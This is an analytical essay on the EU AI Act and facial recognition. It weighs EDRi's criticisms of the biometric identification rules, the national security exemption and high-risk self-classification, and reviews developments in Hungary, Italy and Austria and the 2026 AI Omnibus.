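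EDRi's most serious charge was that the Act could legitimise live facial recognition. It wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed the practice, and that governments now had a template for doing so. Legally, the Act narrowed what governments could authorise, and recital 38 specifies that the Act does not itself give police a legal basis for processing personal data. But it could still have the political effect EDRi feared, because a minister can now present a law on live facial recognition as an application of EU rules.

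The coalition also argued that the rules on recorded footage set a lower threshold than existing data protection law, because suspicion of any crime might be enough. But Article 26(10) limits each use to what is strictly necessary and leaves the Law Enforcement Directive in force, so the older standard still applies. The risk is that police will treat the Act's conditions as sufficient.

Alexandra Geese, a Green MEP who had wanted a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance, was less critical. She said that without the Act "we would have no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable", according to Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space*. The bans' narrowness was partly intentional. Slides on the original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, described the bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation".

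### The national security exemption

Article 2(3) exempts from the Act any AI system that a public body or private company places on the market or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The governments' justification, in recital 24, is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital adds that security work has its own operational needs and is already subject to specific national rules.

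EDRi and its partners replied that a blanket exemption has no justification in the EU treaties and contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice. Ella Jakubowska, then EDRi's head of policy, told Computer Weekly that the exemption gave countries and companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The groups accepted that national security can justify exceptions, but wanted each one assessed individually under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also objected to the lack of a clear national procedure for checking whether a threat was real and serious enough.

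The joint analysis cited no judgments, but two from October 2020 are directly relevant. *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* concerned national laws that required telecommunications companies to hand over or store data for security purposes. Governments relied on Article 4(2) in those cases too, and the court ruled that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

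Those judgments only partly support EDRi's argument. The court was interpreting a directive that already regulated the companies involved, and it did not hold that lawmakers must extend every new law to national security. It also accepted that the directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. By analogy, EDRi's argument is stronger against exempting companies that sell surveillance systems to security services than against exempting security services that run their own.

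The European Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, adopted the court's definition of national security. It covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism, but not ordinary crime. Recital 24 already sets another limit by requiring a provider that markets a system for both policing and national security to comply with the Act, although a security service may still use the system without being subject to the Act.

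EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* credited the guidelines with closing a "dangerous loophole" around what counts as national security, but still called for the blanket exemption to be removed. Governments now have less room to label ordinary policing as national security, but a use that does qualify is still exempt from every rule in the Act, and nobody has to verify the claim in advance. The guidelines are also non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so the courts still have to settle the limits of the exemption.

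### Who decides what is high-risk

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every AI system with a use listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing asylum claims, was high-risk. The Council's version of December 2022 excluded from this category systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision, and Parliament's version of June 2023 excluded those that posed no significant risk. Parliament's version required providers claiming this exemption to notify a national authority, which had three months to object. The final law kept an exemption but dropped this advance check.

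Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming asylum documents by type could qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, such as software that scores applicants on their personal characteristics.

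The provider makes this decision itself and needs no approval before selling the system, but it must document its reasons, register the system and show the documentation to authorities on request. The joint analysis called the result "a self-regulatory exercise" and blamed heavy industry lobbying. It objected mainly that a company can exempt itself from obligations that would cost it money. For policing and migration, the registration is not public and omits the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption, so outsiders cannot challenge those reasons.

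The case for the exemption is that Annex III lists broad areas, and some software used in them has little effect on anyone. Recital 53 gives the examples of programs that detect duplicate applications or translate documents. Without the exemption, these would be subject to the same requirements as a system that recommends whom to hire. "Self-regulation" is also too strong a description, because the law sets the criteria, and authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But authorities must first find the error, usually after the system is in use. Parliament's proposed advance notification would have met much of EDRi's objection while still exempting trivial software.

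### The May 2024 guide and national bans

With the text settled, EDRi turned to national governments. Its *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), written by Jakubowska, advised campaigners to use Article 5(5), which lets member states adopt stricter laws on RBI. It offered model wording for a ban on all RBI, live or retrospective and by any user. A simpler option was to stop governments from passing an authorising law, since the EU ban would then apply in full. Jakubowska thought this safer where support for a national ban was weak, but more vulnerable to a change of government. She considered Germany and Austria the most promising. Austria had formally objected that the ban's exceptions were "too far-reaching".

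If a government did legislate, campaigners were to seek narrower exceptions, for example by removing "foreseeable" terrorist threats or raising the sentence threshold from four years to six. They could also complain to regulators or challenge the law in court. Jakubowska acknowledged that the strategy replaced one EU-wide campaign with up to 27 national ones.

The guide was a working document that EDRi expected to revise, and several of its legal claims do not match the Act. Its summary says the Act already prohibits RBI by private companies and by public authorities other than police, but a later passage correctly says the Act does not ban these uses. Recital 39 notes that data protection authorities have already prohibited some such uses under the GDPR. EDRi inferred that the GDPR's exceptions can never cover RBI, but the recital describes the prohibition as subject to limited exceptions.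 A shop that scans its customers' faces is therefore probably breaking the GDPR, and campaigners would have to rely on that law to stop it.

Jakubowska also wrote that police can skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, but Article 5(2) lets them postpone only registration. She warned that in some countries a police body could authorise live identification, but Article 5(3) requires an administrative authority to be independent. Her concern is better founded for recorded footage, because Article 26(10) does not require independence. The guide also claimed that post RBI is in effect banned until each country updates its law. Article 26(10) sets no such condition, although police still need a legal basis under the Law Enforcement Directive.

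The guide's claim that biometric systems always need a third-party assessment before sale relies on recital 125, which describes them as the exception to self-assessment. But under Article 43, which is binding, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards (the official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements) can assess its own system or use an outside body. An outside assessment is compulsory only if such standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, and no common specifications from the Commission fill the gap. As standards become available, more providers of facial recognition will be able to assess their own systems.

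## Enforcement, national facial recognition and the AI Omnibus, 2025 to 2026

The Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but its rules on fines and national supervisors did not apply until 2 August that year. Between those dates, Hungary adopted a law that EDRi regards as a breach of the ban on live identification.

### Hungary's law on protesters

Hungary's amendments of March 2025 allowed police to use facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and over minor infractions. EDRi treated this as real-time remote biometric identification and argued that it did not meet the AI Act's criteria. If the matching is live, the breach is hard to dispute, because the Act does not allow live searches over minor infractions and a peaceful march does not fit its exceptions for victims, missing people and grave threats.

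The ban would cover a system that returned names during the march, even though a government defending the law could say that police match photographs afterwards, because the Act treats identification after a short delay as real-time. If police waited until the next day, they would be using post RBI, and the Act's conditions on that are not yet in force. Once they are, Article 26(10) should stop police from searching for marchers with no link to a criminal offence.

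The national authorities that supervise police use of AI are poorly placed to act when their own parliament has authorised the practice. The European Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. A year after the Act entered into force, EDRi wrote that the EU had not intervened, despite persistent pressure from civil society. No court appears to have ruled since on whether the amendments break the Act.

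### Italy's decree

Italy authorised live facial recognition in a law meant to bring national rules into line with the AI Act, although the Act does not require any country to allow the practice. EDRi had warned in 2024 that governments would do this. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 entered into force on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, called this a deployment, but the decree created a legal power, and its entry into force does not show that any police force has used it.

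Italian police had used facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium without such a law. In May 2025 the data protection authority demanded that the Interior Ministry suspend it, and the ministry complied the next day, according to IrpiMedia (2026).

Article 8 of the decree allows police to use live identification in public places preventively, either against a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, or to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Under the text that ministers approved on 4 August, as described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, a police chief or provincial commander applies to the public prosecutor, who must define the area, specify the people sought and limit the operation to 15 days, which can be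 extended by another 15. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose.

In urgent cases police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. The prosecutor then has another 24 hours to decide, whereas the Act sets no deadline. A separate procedure for criminal investigations requires a judge's authorisation, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze.

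The prosecutor's role was controversial. Il Post pointed out that elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure an impartial judge gives this kind of authorisation, because the prosecutor represents one side. The Act requires authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority, and Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary. But in *Prokuratuur* (2021), a case about access to phone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs investigations and may later bring charges is not independent enough to authorise access. Italy could reply that preventive searches under Article 8 come before any prosecution. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether that difference matters.

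The deletion rule may also conflict with the Act. If police lack authorisation, they must stop and delete everything, but the August text exempted data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis" without listing the cases. The Act's deletion rule for live identification contains no similar exception. The data protection authority had warned in July that an open exception like this would substantially weaken existing safeguards.

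Article 10 of the decree lets police add facial recognition to existing video surveillance systems. According to noze, the data protection authority objected to an earlier version that allowed automatic biometric processing of everyone in a venue. The authority considered this inconsistent with Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which permits targeted searches for suspects and convicted people but did not yet apply to any police force. The decree, revised in response, reportedly lets cameras record without biometric processing, permits matching only after an offence, and requires deletion after seven days unless an investigation is open.

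This time the Commission responded publicly, and Eunews' *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (2026) reported its spokesperson's warning in late July 2026 that the Act bans live identification in public "barring strictly limited exceptions". Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported that the government then approved the decree with changes. These cannot be attributed to the warning alone, since the data protection authority had objected about two weeks earlier and the governing parties disagreed among themselves. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, had defended the decree in June by stressing that live identification would be exceptional. But Il Sole 24 Ore quoted him as including threats from "other crimes of particular social concern", which sounds broader than the threats to life and safety in the Act.

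### Austria's ruling on recorded images

Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned of the search only when he asked to see his data. The digital rights group epicenter.works, an EDRi member, complained on his behalf. Austria's data protection authority ruled that the search was unlawful, the group announced in July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

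Police had relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, a general provision on comparing identification data that legislators wrote for fingerprint records. The complaint made two arguments under the Law Enforcement Directive, and the authority accepted both. First, national law must define the aims of the processing, the data involved and its purposes, but section 75 does not mention facial recognition. Second, the law itself must contain safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Police had cited their internal procedures, but the authority found these insufficient.

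According to epicenter.works, every search since 2020 that relied only on this law was unlawful. The authority's reasoning seems to apply to all of them, although it was deciding one complaint and its rulings can be appealed. The group also described an Austrian whom facial recognition software wrongly identified as the leader of a criminal organisation, which led to an international arrest warrant and two months in prison.

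The ruling shows that campaigners can challenge retrospective matching without waiting for the AI Act, as long as the national law is vague. It does not establish that a precise law with safeguards would fail. The government could respond with such a law, and campaigners would then have to argue about necessity and proportionality.

No member state appears to have passed the full ban on RBI that EDRi proposed in its 2024 guide, and EDRi was still calling for such bans a year after the Act entered into force. Austria had been one of EDRi's best hopes for a ban, but police there were already searching a large database under a law designed for fingerprints.

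The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) has a project on police use of remote biometric identification (RBI) because, it says, the technology can affect freedom of expression and non-discrimination as well as privacy and data protection. FRA published a paper on police facial recognition in November 2019, before EDRi launched its campaign. It advises EU institutions and governments but has no power to stop a deployment.

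### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. Its main purpose was to postpone most duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply less than nine months later. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they had exempted from the high-risk category under Article 6(3).

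Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. EDRi urged MEPs to reject it, but Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. After the Council's approval, the text became Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July. Stringhi (2026), in *Osservatorio 2 2026*, notes that it also amends the EU's regulations on civil aviation and machinery. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to noze, six days before the original deadline.

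Duties for systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, such as policing and employment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls this a delay of 15 months, but it is 16. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### What the delay means for police

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses under Annex III, but not the ban on live identification. Those uses include retrospective remote biometric identification (post RBI), so police do not yet have to meet the conditions in Article 26(10), including the need for authorisation and the rule against untargeted searches.

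Many police forces will not have to comply until after December 2027. Systems already on the market before that date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A police force that started using a face-matching system in November 2027 and did not modify it could search recordings for almost three years before the Act required it to seek authorisation. The duties would apply at once to a newly marketed system that went into use a month later.

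The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act. The Omnibus added 16 months in which police can acquire systems that benefit from it. As EDRi pointed out, this gives providers an incentive to sell before the deadline. Police remain bound by the Law Enforcement Directive and national law throughout, as the Austrian case shows, but for now they avoid a uniform EU rule on who must approve a search and how they must document it.

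### EDRi's analysis of the deal

In June 2026, EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, published an analysis in which they concluded that the Omnibus weakened the Act and should never have existed. But they also identified two safeguards that had survived.

The first was registration under Article 6(3). The Commission's proposal would have left only internal documents, which authorities could request but might not know existed. Parliament and Council kept the duty to register after what EDRi described as a hard push by civil society and many partners. However, the public entry will contain less, because providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or give their reasons for claiming the exemption. The original Act already left those reasons out of registrations for policing and migration, so the change mainly affects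 areas such as employment, education and public services.

The requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments also remains, but deployers may now refer to an existing data protection assessment where the two overlap. EDRi accepted that this could avoid duplication, but feared that deployers would use it to skip the broader assessment. A data protection assessment may cover in detail how police store facial images but barely address whether people will stay away from a demonstration. The effect of the change will depend largely on the template that the Commission's AI Office produces.

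EDRi objected more strongly to the new treatment of machinery. AI in machines will now come under the EU's machinery rules instead of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. Those rules deal with physical safety, but a system that sets the pace of work in a factory can also monitor workers or treat some of them unfairly. EDRi believes a narrower definition of "safety component" adds to the problem because a provider could describe such a system as an efficiency tool. The text limits that risk by still covering systems whose failure would endanger health or safety, but this does not address surveillance or discrimination.

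For biometric surveillance, the changes to oversight matter more. Article 77 of the original Act let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain documents about high-risk systems directly. They must now go through the market surveillance authorities. A recital preserves any direct powers they have under other laws, so the effect will vary between countries. EDRi expects delays and less independent scrutiny, especially of police and migration systems, for which the public database is least informative.

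EDRi also criticised a provision that lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Developers need this data to check, for example, whether facial recognition performs worse on black people. The provision requires that the processing be necessary and secure, and that the data be deleted. EDRi was concerned that the permission extends to systems outside the high-risk category, which regulators supervise much less closely. It also opposed extending simplified requirements to companies with up to about 750 employees, since a firm of that size can sell surveillance tools to many police forces.

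### New bans through the wrong procedure

The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate images without consent and one on systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. EDRi called the harms real and severe but objected to how lawmakers added the bans.

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. EDRi wanted lawmakers to use that process, with proper consultation of the people affected. It argued that vague wording about intimacy could harm sex workers and lead companies to remove lawful sexual content or health information. It also feared that developers of general-purpose systems would be liable merely because someone misused their product. The final text partly addresses this by covering systems intended for such material and systems whose providers failed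 to prevent a foreseeable and reproducible result.

The procedural objection is weaker than EDRi suggests. A review under Article 112 cannot create a ban by itself, so Parliament and Council would still have had to pass an amendment, as they did here. Waiting would have given them better evidence and perhaps clearer wording, but the practice would have stayed outside the Act's bans for longer. EDRi's objection that lawmakers were selective is stronger. They added new bans to a supposedly technical file, but left police free to use emotion recognition and companies free to export systems banned in the EU.

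### The case for simplification

The Commission justified the delay mainly by citing the lack of technical standards and guidance. Without harmonised standards, for example, a provider of facial recognition cannot assess its own system. Enforcing the duties before the standards were ready would have made companies guess what regulators expected.

EDRi replied that the Commission should have supplied guidance and funded regulators instead of reopening the law. Those steps would have helped, but they could not have produced finished standards by August 2026. The Commission's argument is weaker for some duties, however. Police can ask a court for authorisation or record a search in a case file without a technical standard, so lawmakers could have postponed the technical requirements for providers and let Article 26(10) apply on time.

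Other critics thought the Act still demanded too much. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. During the Omnibus negotiations, industry and the German government pressed to change how the Act treats industrial AI, and some proposals would have removed many more products from its direct requirements. Supporters argue that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules for one product. They succeeded on machinery, but the treatment of medical devices and toys did not change.

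EDRi took this pressure as a sign that more demands would follow. It complained that the Commission had relied on "reality check" discussions with industry, carried out no robust impact assessment and made little use of the Act's advisory forum. EDRi argued that companies had learned they could attack a rule again between its adoption and its application. The size of Parliament's majority suggests that most MEPs were less worried about that precedent, or accepted it in exchange for more time.

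### The companion proposal on data protection

The same package also included the Data Omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR and the EU's rules on the privacy of electronic communications. It had not become law when EDRi published its analysis in June 2026, and Parliament and Council do not appear to have agreed on a text since.

One disputed part of the proposal would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI development datasets where removing it is impossible or disproportionately difficult. Supporters can argue that a developer working with billions of web pages cannot find every reference to somebody's health or religion. EDRi answers that the exception would make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also objects to narrowing what counts as personal data in practice, because the GDPR does not protect information outside that category.

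Any such change could affect private facial recognition more than the AI Omnibus did, because the main barrier to shops scanning customers' faces is the GDPR, not the AI Act.
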